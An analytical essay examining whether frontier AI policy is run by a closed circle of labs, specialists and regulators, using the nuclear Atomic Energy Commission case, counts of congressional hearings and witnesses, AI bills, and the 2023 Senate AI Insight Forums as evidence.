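# Does a Closed Circle of Labs, Specialists and Regulators Govern Frontier AI?

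## What a policy monopoly is and how to recognise one

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model from two years ago may be ordinary today. These models write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and only a handful of companies have the money, chips and staff to build them. Since about 2023, governments have overseen these models through laws, executive orders, voluntary commitments and testing agreements.

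Three groups recur in that mixture. The first is the labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the models. A lab sees what a new model can do before anyone else and decides when to release it. It would also have to follow any rule.

The specialists are people outside government who work on AI risk or AI policy: university researchers, staff of non-profits that test models, think-tank analysts, and members of the committees that write technical standards. The group is small, and people move between it and the labs. An official who wants to know whether a model could help somebody make a weapon may have few other people to ask.

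"Regulators" is the loosest of the three words. In the United States it includes CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which began as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI and took its present name in 2026. In Britain it includes the UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI. Both governments founded these bodies to test models rather than license them, so they are only loosely regulators. The European Union's AI Office does have legal powers over the companies. Legislatures, courts, American state governments and the president can all take decisions away from the officials in these bodies.

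If labs, specialists and regulators settle frontier AI policy largely among themselves, political scientists would call the arrangement a policy monopoly. One well-studied policy monopoly lasted more than twenty years before it broke down.

### The theory

The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones wanted to explain why most government policies barely change from year to year while a few change enormously and suddenly. Their explanation, published in a 1991 article and expanded in the book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), starts with limited attention. Congress and the president can fight over only a few issues at a time, so the rest go to policy subsystems, which are small communities of officials, interest groups and experts that each handle one issue, mostly out of public view.

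A policy subsystem is not necessarily closed. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, allow for subsystems in which several interests compete, as well as ones that are breaking up or still becoming independent. They reserve the term "policy monopoly" for a subsystem that a single interest dominates. The 1993 definition, quoted in Cairney's *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011), requires both an identifiable institution that makes policy on the issue and limits who else can take part, and a powerful idea that supports the institution.

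That idea is the policy image, the way people commonly understand an issue, including both facts and feelings. People once associated nuclear power with technical expertise and economic progress, and later with danger and environmental damage, though the reactors had changed little. Cairney explains that a good image helps the members of a monopoly present the problem as solved except for the details, as dull, or as too technical for outsiders to contribute. Members also learn to keep their disputes private, because a member who appeals to a wider audience brings in people who will dilute everyone's influence, including his own.

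A venue is an institution with the authority to decide, such as a congressional committee, an agency, a court or a state legislature. American government has many venues, and a group that loses in one can try another. Baumgartner and Jones made this central to *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems* (1991), where they argue that a subsystem may heavily favour an industry while other venues remain open to people who dislike the result. Once one of those venues takes up the issue, the process can reinforce itself. A new image of the issue attracts people who had thought it was none of their business. They bring it to a new venue, where a hearing or a ruling makes the new image more respectable, and that attracts more people. Baumgartner and Jones use "subsystem collapse" for the point at which interests unfriendly to the industry can intervene in ways that matter, and they add that collapse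 is a matter of degree.

Baumgartner and Jones's method was mostly counting. *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, their 1991 proposal for the book, describes coding magazine and newspaper indexes, congressional records, directories of associations and regulatory data for eight issues, from pesticides to child abuse, and then plotting the trends over fifty to eighty years. The long span matters because a subsystem that looks settled on any one day may be halfway to breaking up, and they warn that any label for a subsystem describes it only at one moment.

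### How nuclear power was closed and then opened

In 1946 Congress gave control of nearly all atomic matters to two bodies. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five civilian members, ran the programme, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with eighteen members from the House and Senate, oversaw the AEC. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of whether to copy the Joint Committee for intelligence oversight, describes its unusual powers. Every bill on atomic energy went to the Joint Committee, and when the House and Senate passed different versions, its members reconciled them. The AEC had a legal duty to keep it "fully and currently informed", and no other committee saw the restricted data. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years but did not know how many atomic weapons the military owned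 until he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

Over time it became hard to tell which body was overseeing the other. Craig Hosmer, a member of the committee, complained in 1960 that nobody clearly understood which policy questions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC. People also moved between the two. James Ramey ran the committee's staff from 1956, and in 1962 President Kennedy nominated him to the AEC, where, according to Power Magazine, he became a major power and stayed until 1973. A shared purpose held the two bodies together. Committee members wanted nuclear power to expand quickly.

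A 1954 law opened the field to private companies and left the AEC to both promote and license reactors. *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1962*, the official history by the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes an early conflict between the two jobs. In January 1956, a group of utilities asked to build a fast breeder, an experimental type of reactor, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts concluded that it didn't have enough information to say the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC granted a conditional permit anyway, by three votes to one, and refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan. It offered the Joint Committee a copy only if the committee would keep it confidential.

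The committee was furious, and in 1957 its chairman, Clinton Anderson, got a law passed that made the panel's licensing reports public and required public hearings on reactor applications. He attached these reforms to a bill the industry badly wanted, which provided $500 million of government insurance against accidents. So members of the monopoly had real quarrels, but this one was over who should be told what, and all the parties still wanted the reactors built.

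Few outsiders objected at the time. The handful of opinion polls were favourable and press coverage was glowing. Then the industry grew faster than its overseers could manage. Manufacturers sold four nuclear plants in 1965, twenty in 1966 and thirty-one in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half while its caseload rose by about 600 percent. The new reactors were also far larger than any then running, which raised safety questions that experience could not answer.

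Criticism now came from several sides. In January 1969 *Sports Illustrated* attacked the AEC over the hot water that plants were putting into rivers. That May, Minnesota ordered one plant to keep its radioactive releases to about 3 percent of what the AEC allowed. In the autumn John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a laboratory the AEC funded, estimated that the permitted dose of radiation would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if the whole population received it. Most radiation experts thought they were wrong, but their estimate still hurt the AEC more than an outsider's would have.

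In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers at the AEC's test site in Idaho drained a small, electrically heated model of a reactor core and then turned on the emergency cooling. About 90 percent of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model was nine inches long, compared with twelve feet for a real core, and differed from a power reactor in other ways, so the result settled little. The AEC still tried to keep the result quiet, even from the Joint Committee, and rushed out interim safety rules in June 1971. When the news spread, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics founded two years earlier, attacked the rules as vague. The AEC then held hearings that it hoped would close the matter. They ran for 135 days, filled more than 22,000 pages and showed the public that the AEC's own experts disagreed with one another.

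Getting into the licensing process could take little effort. In the spring of 1971 a critic named Dan Ford came across an AEC notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily bulletin, that gave the public thirty days to ask for a hearing on a new plant at Plymouth, Massachusetts. No newspaper had mentioned the notice. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* (2019), Ford decided to make sure a hearing took place and began by writing to the Boston papers.

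The next challenge to the AEC came in the courts. The new National Environmental Policy Act required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their actions, and the AEC had read its duties under the Act as narrowly as it could. In July 1971 a federal appeals court, ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, held that this reading "makes a mockery of the Act". The AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, chose not to appeal. In October he told an industry audience to stop expecting the AEC to fight the industry's political battles.

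In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and divided its work between the NRC, which would regulate, and a separate agency for energy research. Other committees took over parts of the Joint Committee's jurisdiction, and Congress abolished the Joint Committee in August 1977. The monopoly had already gone by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, which many people remember as the moment nuclear power lost public support.

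According to the NRC's account of its own founding, supporters as well as opponents of nuclear power agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies. President Nixon had asked Congress for a new agency after the 1973 oil embargo, partly in the hope of faster licensing. A theory about images and venues explains why the AEC was so weak by 1974, but it explains less well why Congress abolished it that year.

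### A monopoly is not the same as capture

To show that a policy monopoly exists, it is enough to show who makes the decisions, where they make them, and what idea supports the arrangement. This does not require proof of regulatory capture, which is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers.

In the nuclear case, much of the pressure came from government and was directed at industry. Private companies hesitated over the cost and risk, and the Joint Committee repeatedly threatened to have the AEC build plants itself if they did not move faster. The NRC's historians also point to safety requirements that AEC staff imposed against the industry's wishes, and they credit the AEC with twenty years of "conscientious regulation". The NRC succeeded the AEC, so its history calls for some caution. Still, a closed group can do careful work, and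 this one arguably often did.

Industry can also win disputes that are open to outsiders, because companies have many ways to sway officials without shutting anybody out. In the 1980s the owners of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire wanted an operating licence, and neighbouring Massachusetts tried to stop them by refusing to help plan an evacuation. In 1988 the NRC wrote a new rule that let it judge the utility's own evacuation plan, and Seabrook got its licence. New York State used the same tactic against the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and Shoreham's owner agreed never to run it. Governors, protesters and national newspapers were involved in both fights, so neither was anything like a policy monopoly. Whether the Seabrook decision was capture depends on whether the plant was safe enough to license, which we can't determine by counting committees.

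### Five signs and four accounts

The nuclear case gives five signs of a policy monopoly. Each comes from Baumgartner and Jones's definition or their history of the case, though they do not present the signs as a checklist.

1. Closed membership. The same few people and organisations make policy for years and move between its institutions, as Ramey did.
2. One controlling venue. The issue has a single home with real authority, and rivals cannot get hold of it. The Joint Committee had this by law.
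3. One favourable policy image. Nearly everyone who counts describes the issue in the same approving terms. In the 1950s the terms were cheap electricity and peaceful atoms.
4. Low public attention. Outsiders leave the details to the experts.
5. Outcomes that stay stable when governments change. The chair of the Joint Committee passed between Democrats and Republicans four times from 1947 to 1955, and the committee went on wanting more reactors.

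Closed membership, the single venue and the favourable image are stronger signs than low attention and stability, because they are part of the definition. Low attention and stability are closer to symptoms and can have other causes. Low attention also fits the nuclear case least neatly. The Department of Energy's *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* describes a vigorous and sometimes heated public debate from the beginning. In the 1950s, though, that debate was about how far the government should go in encouraging nuclear power, and hardly touched on whether the country should have it at all. The monopoly therefore probably depended less on public silence than on that second question staying out of the debate.

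These signs can be compared with four accounts of how frontier AI is governed. According to one, a closed monopoly governs it, as the AEC and the Joint Committee once governed reactors.

Another explanation is that the field has not yet formed into a subsystem. People come and go, nobody is in charge of the issue, and whichever committee or agency happens to pick it up deals with it. This is normal for a new subject, and *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) found that early AI policy in the American states was much like this.

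A third possibility is that a few specialists write the tests and standards for AI in closed technical venues while politicians argue about AI in public. This idea goes back to an old dispute over whether small circles run American policy. Hugh Heclo argued in 1978 that scholars who looked for closed triangles of agencies, committees and lobbies were missing the large, shifting networks that had grown up around them. Cairney accepts this but warns against taking it too far, because a closed community can survive inside an open network and make the important decisions.

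The last account is presidential control, in which the president decides with a small group he chooses and a successor can undo the result. This arrangement may look as closed as a monopoly while it lasts.

| Sign | Closed monopoly | Field not yet formed | Closed technical venues in an open fight | Control by the president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed membership | Yes | No | Only in the technical venues | Yes, but each president picks anew |
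| One controlling venue | Yes | No | No | Yes, the White House |
| One favourable image | Yes | No | Only among the specialists | Only the current president's |
| Low public attention | Yes | Either way | Only for the technical work | Either way |
| Stable when governments change | Yes | No | Only the technical work | No |

Finding the same few people at every meeting does little to distinguish a policy monopoly from presidential control, or from closed technical committees working during a public dispute. A change of president is a better test. If the people, the purpose and the policy all survive it, presidential control becomes a doubtful explanation. If only the testing and the standards survive, control by closed technical committees looks like the best explanation.

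### When there are no rules

Nearly all of these accounts fit a case in which a serious question about frontier AI has no binding rule, and still has none after an election. Perhaps nobody governs the question, or perhaps insiders govern it very successfully by making sure it never comes up.

Bachrach and Baratz (1962) gave the classic account of this problem in *Two Faces of Power*. They argued that, besides winning decisions, a group can exercise power by upholding values and procedures that keep certain issues from ever reaching a decision. When this works best, there is no decision to examine. They were answering Robert Dahl, who had studied the city of New Haven and held that the way to find out who has power is to examine actual decisions and see who gets their way. A citizens' commission there never vetoed anything the mayor proposed, and Dahl concluded that it was close to powerless.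 Bachrach and Baratz thought it just as plausible that the mayor was careful never to propose anything the commission would dislike. A group can hold this kind of power without plotting, and its members may not notice that they dominate if nobody has ever seriously challenged their position.

An argument like this can explain any outcome. The commission's failure to use its veto is taken as a sign of power, but using it would have been too. Dahl's insistence on concrete cases guards against this problem, even if it looks stubborn. The dispute went on for years, and Bachrach and Baratz were still defending their position against another critic, Geoffrey Debnam, in *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975).

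The nuclear case has an example that fits both readings. In the 1960s the AEC had no rules on the hot water that reactors discharged. It said the law gave it authority only over radiation, and the Justice Department and the federal courts agreed. This gap began as an accident of drafting, but the AEC, an insider, then helped keep it open. When members of Congress introduced bills to give it authority over this discharge, it opposed them unless coal and oil plants had to meet the same conditions, because it feared that nuclear power would lose its competitive position.

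The matter is settled there because somebody tried to fill the gap and a record exists of who resisted. The most useful evidence to look for in AI is the same kind: bills, draft rules and petitions that died, along with who opposed them and why. If nobody ever made a proposal, the simpler explanation is usually that nobody was governing, though officials may have guessed what the reaction would be and kept quiet. Interviews and internal papers can sometimes reveal this, but they tend to come out late. In early 1971, for example, the AEC did not disclose that it was holding back the results from Idaho.

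A policy monopoly can also show itself when an issue reaches a venue that the insiders do not run. Minnesota set its own radiation limit soon after environmentalists raised the subject there, which suggests that people wanted stricter rules and that Washington had been a poor place to ask for them. A single case proves little, since another state may simply have different politics, but several would be more persuasive.

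Another test is whether insiders can get a rule when they want one, as members of a working monopoly can. In 1957 the nuclear companies wanted accident insurance from the government. A General Electric executive told the Joint Committee that without it his company would stop work on a plant it was already building, and Congress passed the insurance law that August. If the labs and specialists have seriously and repeatedly asked for a particular federal law and failed to get it, then keeping issues off the agenda cannot fully explain its absence, and they have less control over the venue that matters than a monopoly requires.

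## Counting hearings, witnesses and committees in Congress

Baumgartner and Jones found policy monopolies largely by counting public records, and Congress produces many such records. Someone with no knowledge of reactors could probably have spotted the nuclear monopoly from a list of every hearing on atomic energy in the 1950s, because one committee would have held most of them. This method is harder to apply to AI, partly because it is unclear what counts as an AI hearing.

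Researchers usually measure four things. The number of hearings in a year shows how much attention Congress is paying. Each committee's share of those hearings shows whether one committee handles most of the issue. The witnesses' employers show which organisations are represented. The tone of hearings and bills, which researchers judge by reading them or by counting favourable and unfavourable words, is a proxy for the policy image. Under a monopoly, one would expect few hearings, nearly all in one committee, with friendly witnesses.

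### Scoring concentration

Squaring each committee's share of the hearings and adding up the squares gives a number for the second measurement. Economists call this sum the Herfindahl index and use it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

If Congress holds ten hearings on an issue, eight in one committee and one each in two others, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Their squares are 0.64, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to a score of 0.66. If five committees hold two hearings each, every share is 0.2, every square is 0.04, and the score is 0.20. One committee holding all ten would score 1. Dividing 1 by the score gives the number of committees that would produce the same score if they split the hearings equally, which is about one and a half in the first example and five in the second.

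A rising score means that fewer committees are handling the issue, as would happen if a closed subsystem were forming. A falling score means that other committees are claiming part of it. For an old issue, a falling score may be an early sign that a monopoly is breaking up, but a new issue can score low from the start because no committee controls it yet.

Small numbers distort the index, since four hearings can't score below 0.25 even if each is held by a different committee. The index also gives all committees equal weight, although a committee that can write the law matters far more than one that can only ask questions.

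### Many committees, and no agreed list

Congress paid little attention to AI before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5 witnesses at AI hearings in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Between 2017 and 2025, a total of 113 witnesses spoke about AI governance in general and 74 about national security and defence. The rest spoke about subjects such as finance, education and health, so a good part of this activity had little to do with frontier AI or who controls the labs.

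Several committees held hearings on AI. Akin Gump's *Congressional Committees Continue AI Hearings in 2024* (2024) records two Senate committee hearings on 10 January 2024, one on AI in government services and the other on AI in journalism. The Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence* counted at least eight committees with AI hearings in the first half of 2025, and more than two dozen with some claim to the subject. If those eight had held equal numbers of hearings, the score would be 0.125. The true score was probably higher, because committees rarely divide work evenly, but law firms' published lists don't suggest that any one committee dominated. K&L Gates' *Committees on Capitol Hill Continue Debate on Future of Emerging Technologies* (2025) highlighted four hearings from that spring, including one by Senate Armed Services on cyber operations and one by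 House Oversight on data centres' power use. The R Street Institute, a think tank, reviewed three House hearings, which dealt with competition with China, state regulation of algorithms, and the government's own use of AI.

Congress kept up the pace of hearings into the autumn. Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025) lists four in one week of September, and in October BGR Group's *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025) described almost every committee as holding hearings and introducing bills. BGR is a lobbying firm, and firms that sell advice about Congress have some reason to make it look busy, but the hearings they list are on the public record.

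The lead on AI also moved between committees when the Senate changed hands. In 2023 and 2024, a Judiciary subcommittee under Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, ran a six-part series called "Oversight of AI". In 2025, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, released an AI framework and a first bill, the SANDBOX Act. By contrast, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy kept its jurisdiction and purpose through several changes of party control.

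An exact count of AI hearings would need a rule about what to include, and the available lists follow different rules. An online tracker, *Hearings*, includes any meeting with AI in its title or in the committee's name. In May 2026 it listed "Court Packing: A Threat to the Supreme Court's Legitimacy" because the House subcommittee responsible for it has AI in its name. The Congressional Research Service's *House Full Committee Hearings* is too narrow for this purpose because it leaves out subcommittees and roundtables. It would miss a 2026 House Oversight roundtable at which, Newsday reported, AI executives and academics met with lawmakers. A similar rule for the Senate would miss Blumenthal's entire series.

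Existing collections of transcripts are only partly useful. *C-QUERI* (2025) covers 16,130 hearings but stops in April 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released. *CoCoHD* (2024) sorts hearings by committee and chamber, as the index requires, but someone would still have to identify those about frontier AI.

### Who sat at the witness table

The closest study of AI witnesses is Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). It covers the six "Oversight of AI" hearings, which had 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then marked recurring ideas in the testimony in passages of one to six lines. She concluded that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry".

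Her appendix lists every witness with a category, so anyone can recount. Some witnesses have two labels. Gary Marcus of New York University and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, for example, appear under both academia and tech industry. Others used to work in industry. The total depends heavily on how one counts these people.

| Who counts as tech industry | Witnesses | Share of 21 |
|---|---|---|
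| Only those with no other label | 8 | 38% |
| Also Marcus and Bengio | 10 | 48% |
| Also Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the start-up Hugging Face | 11 | 52% |
| Also two former industry figures, Helen Toner and William Saunders | 13 | 62% |

The body of the paper gives another figure, ten industry representatives out of sixteen participants, which doesn't match the 21 people in the appendix. On the strictest count, industry was the largest group but well short of a majority. "Overwhelmingly" overstates even a 62 percent share.

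The right count depends on the question. For regulatory capture, the relevant witnesses are those who spoke for the companies. Saunders fits poorly in that count because he had left OpenAI and testified at a hearing called "Insiders' Perspectives". For closed membership, the broader count makes more sense because former staff come from the same small circle even when they criticise it. Gofman and Tamplin, for example, attacked the AEC's radiation limits but worked at a laboratory the AEC funded.

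The label "tech industry" also covers very different businesses. Only two of the 21 witnesses ran labs, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Three more came from Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM. The other three industry witnesses headed small companies that make or detect synthetic media, and testified about election deepfakes. Nobody testified twice in the series, though six hearings are too few to conclude much from that.

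### Compared with what?

Committees studying an industry naturally call witnesses from it, so 38 or 62 percent means little without a normal rate for comparison. The best source for that rate is *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2022), which covers 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. It sorts witnesses into eighteen types by employer and reports that corporations supplied 8.85 percent, trade associations 6.48 percent and agricultural groups 1.64 percent, so business as a whole supplied about 17 percent. A later version of the collection, described in *Who Testifies in Congress?* (Ban, Park and You, 2024), is about the same size, with 74,077 hearings and 731,810 witnesses, starting in 1961.

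For a consistent comparison, one can apply their rule to Leach's 21 witnesses and sort them by current employer alone. Marcus and Bengio then count as academics, Mitchell counts under Hugging Face, and three people from the media business move to the corporate group.

| Type of witness | All hearings, 1960–2018 | "Oversight of AI", 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Business, including trade associations | 17% | 12 of 21 (57%) |
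| Universities and think tanks | 8% | 7 of 21 (33%) |
| Federal agencies | 25% | None |
| Membership associations and labour unions | 12% | None |

Business made up more than three times its usual share of the witnesses, and researchers about four times theirs. Federal officials and organisations with large memberships were absent, and the only official who testified was New Hampshire's secretary of state. If labs, specialists and regulators do form a closed circle, only the labs and specialists were represented here.

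The comparison has weaknesses. The base rate ends in 2018, before frontier AI was a subject in Congress, and it averages over every topic from farming to veterans' benefits. Business witnesses have always been more common in some committees, such as Energy and Commerce, than in others. Ban and colleagues also applied the Herfindahl index to witness types within each House hearing and found a narrower mix when the committee was not considering a particular bill. Committees call more corporations, academics and officials while they are exploring a subject, and bring in unions and membership groups once there is a bill to consider. Blumenthal's series was mostly exploratory, so some of its tilt towards companies and professors would be expected for any new subject.

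Congress also has less technical knowledge of its own than it once did. In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised committees on new technologies. Ban and colleagues found that the share of research witnesses then fell by at least 24 percent at the two committees that had used the office most, possibly because staff cuts had left nobody to find such witnesses.

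Leach's series also had a larger share of industry witnesses than other AI hearings of the time. Stanford HAI puts industry at 27 percent of witnesses across all AI hearings in 2023 and 2024. The trend does support her view. Industry's share rose from 13 percent in 2017–2018, when there were very few witnesses of any kind, to 37 percent in 2025, while the government's fell from 35 to 10 percent and academia's from 26 to 15. Stanford HAI calls industry the largest group, though its "other" category, which includes civil society and non-profits, was slightly larger at 38 percent. Despite industry's large gain, no group dominated. The sum of the four groups' squared shares was 0.27 in 2017–2018 and 0.31 in 2025, compared with 0.25 if all four were equal.

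The fall in government witnesses is unexpected because House committees normally invite more officials when the president's party controls the House, as it did in 2025, though the effect is small (2.6 percentage points in Ban and colleagues' data). Committees could get officials to testify about AI when they wanted to. In December 2023, the House Energy and Commerce Committee heard from officials of three federal departments at its first full-committee AI hearing, according to Akin Gump's *House Energy and Commerce Committee Holds First AI Hearing* (2023).

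The labs took little direct part in hearings on one of the biggest questions of 2025, preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *AI at a Crossroads* lists four witnesses for a September hearing on preemption, all academics or think-tank fellows. *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that an Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a broader hearing on AI regulation in May, with witnesses from the AI Now Institute (a critic of the big technology companies), the R Street Institute and the US Chamber of Commerce, as well as an investor. Only Adam Thierer of R Street appeared at both hearings, and in September he argued for preemption. The labs may not have needed to testify if others would make the argument for them, and counting witnesses by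 employer wouldn't show this.

### Bills and their tone

Bills are easier to count than hearings, and they show what members of Congress wanted to do. On the Niskanen Center's podcast episode *Making AI policy* (2025), Heonuk Ha, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, said he had found 204 AI bills from 2021 to 2024, 113 in the House and 91 in the Senate. He had looked for earlier bills and found few. Democrats sponsored roughly 70 percent of the 204. Californians introduced the most, with 30, but the sponsors came from all over the country, including some small states.

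Ha fed short summaries of the bills, usually 50 to 100 words each, to a program that groups words that tend to occur in the same texts. It produced five themes: technology and innovation; government operations and the regulation of content; research and education; data governance; and health care. He measured tone by counting words from lists of positive and negative terms. The bills scored more positive than negative overall, and scores were higher for House bills than Senate bills and for Democrats' bills than Republicans'.

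The measure is crude, as Ha partly admits, so this is only weak evidence of the favourable image a monopoly needs. Summaries leave out detail, and scoring by word list ignores context. A bill to fund AI research will probably score as positive and a bill against deepfakes as negative, whatever their sponsors think of the labs. The five themes are also far from a single accepted idea of what AI is for.

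Very little of this became law. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which follows selected topics, listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to share intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Stanford HAI uses a wider definition and counts 25 AI-related federal laws from 2016 to 2025. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, which sorts AI provisions by what they require, found that they commonly call for evaluations. Some evaluations test whether a system works as specified, and others are meant to predict its effects.

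Many bills could be introduced even if a monopoly kept frontier AI off the agenda, because introducing one takes a member almost no effort and a committee chair can let it die without a vote. But the dead bills show that members did propose legislation, so a lack of proposals can't explain the absence of a broad federal law. Ha's figures don't show who stopped the bills, and ordinary deadlock in Congress would produce much the same figures.

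Leach's reading of the testimony shows its tone more fully than a word count can. She found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead it or China will. In one hearing Senator Cory Booker said there was no putting the genie back in the bottle, and in another Nvidia's chief scientist said much the same. Senators also tended to drop the companies' qualifications. Altman had said that current systems could not yet help cure cancer, but Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses.

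Still, speakers at the hearings warned about AI. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement. It is hard to imagine the overseers of nuclear power in the 1950s, who wanted more reactors, talking this way about them in public. Leach looked for the dominant ideas and did not count how often each one came up or was disputed. Her paper is good evidence that senators borrowed the industry's arguments, but weaker evidence that they heard no others.

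### Heard in public

Witness lists are also hard to interpret, even when counted accurately, because the committee chair decides who testifies, though since 1970 the minority party has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day. Chairs sometimes choose witnesses to represent several points of view and sometimes to promote just one. A long list of executives may mean that companies influence the chair, or that the chair wants to question them publicly. Companies also reach members through lobbyists and private meetings, such as the Senate's closed AI forums of 2023.

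Being invited to testify did not guarantee the specialists influence either. Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had both signed a 2023 open letter asking all labs to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. That July they were two of the three witnesses at Blumenthal's second hearing. Blumenthal said of the pause some experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen."

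## Closed-door meetings, from the 2023 Senate forums to the 2026 White House talks

In the autumn of 2023, while Blumenthal's subcommittee questioned witnesses in public, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, hosted a larger series of private discussions. He held nine "AI Insight Forums" between 13 September and 6 December with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, as co-hosts. The labs have also dealt directly with the White House, most notably in July 2023 and in August and September 2026.

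Closed meetings are some evidence of a policy monopoly, since the AEC and the Joint Committee did much of their business in private. But a private meeting may decide nothing, so it matters what each one produced and whether anyone had to follow it.

### Why Schumer kept the public out

According to VentureBeat, Schumer said that ordinary hearings, which focus on senators' questions, would not work for a subject as complex as AI. He wanted the experts to talk to one another. Axios (2023) reported before the first forum that only the four hosts would question the speakers and that other senators could not make remarks. More than 65 senators attended despite these restrictions.

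The hosts gave further reasons in May 2024, when they published a policy roadmap as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They had wanted an "unvarnished discussion" among people who seldom met, and they said that AI did not fall within any single committee's jurisdiction. This divided jurisdiction counts against a monopoly, which needs one controlling venue. The Senate had no permanent venue for AI, so Schumer improvised a temporary one.

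Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who attended the first forum, called closed sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent" for making laws. The advocacy group Fight for the Future also objected. Others complained about the guest list. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor who spoke at the fourth forum, was unhappy that the first and most visible forum had been so unbalanced, though she thought the later ones were better.

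The forums were closed but not very secret. The hosts released their opening remarks and later published the guests' names and written statements, and many guests described the discussions to reporters. Miller (2023) collected much of this material in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* for Tech Policy Press, a news site. The public never got a transcript, so outsiders can't check who dominated the conversation. Several people at the fourth forum told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, got a notable amount of speaking time, partly because the format was looser than a hearing.

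### Who attended

The table sorts the guests at the second to ninth forums by the first employer that Miller's lists give for each. Business includes investors, consultants, law firms and trade associations, and non-profits include think tanks, civil rights groups and professional bodies.

| Forum | Guests | Business | Universities | Unions | Non-profits | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Innovation | 21 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
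| 3. Workforce | 15 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4. High-impact uses | 16 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 5. Elections | 18 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 6. Privacy and liability | 16 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 7. Transparency and copyright | 19 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 8. Doomsday scenarios | 17 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 9. National security | 21 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 143 | 58 (41%) | 21 (15%) | 13 (9%) | 45 (31%) | 6 (4%) |

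According to Miller, around 60 percent of the first forum's 22 guests came from high-profile technology companies. Including these guests raises the forums' business share to about 43 percent, far above the 17 percent at congressional hearings overall but below the 57 percent in Blumenthal's public series. Unions filled 15 places across the nine forums, while Blumenthal's series had no union witnesses.

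Some of these labels make the guest list look more balanced than it was. Eric Schmidt, for example, counts as a non-profit guest because he chairs a think tank, but he used to run Google. On the other hand, "business" includes Mastercard, Spotify and the Motion Picture Association, and only five of the 143 places in the table went to people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

Hardly anyone came twice, which weakens the idea of a closed membership. Miller counted two people who did, including Schmidt, but that seems slightly too low. Her own lists show Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the union federation, at the second and eighth forums. A list that CDIA, a trade association, compiled from news accounts puts Alex Karp of Palantir and Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association at the first forum, and both returned for the ninth. That still makes only four people out of roughly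 160. Organisations came back more often. Microsoft and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, both sent a different employee to each of three forums in the table.

The people invited did not all have equal influence. At the national security forum, which Miller judged perhaps the least balanced of the nine, Schumer put the first few questions to Schmidt. Most of the technology companies then asked for more government money. Matthew Biggs, the president of an engineers' union, objected to spending billions on "something that we're not even sure about".

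The eighth forum dealt most directly with frontier AI. Schumer began by giving each guest thirty seconds to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. Other guests raised the theory that AI companies exaggerate the danger so that regulation will keep out competitors. The group, which included senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic, quickly dismissed it. Apart from the hosts, only two senators attended any part of the forum.

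### What the roadmap took from the forums

In late November 2023 Schumer said legislation would take "months, not days, not years". A week later, after the last forum, Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in. The hosts' 31-page roadmap also left the work to the committees.

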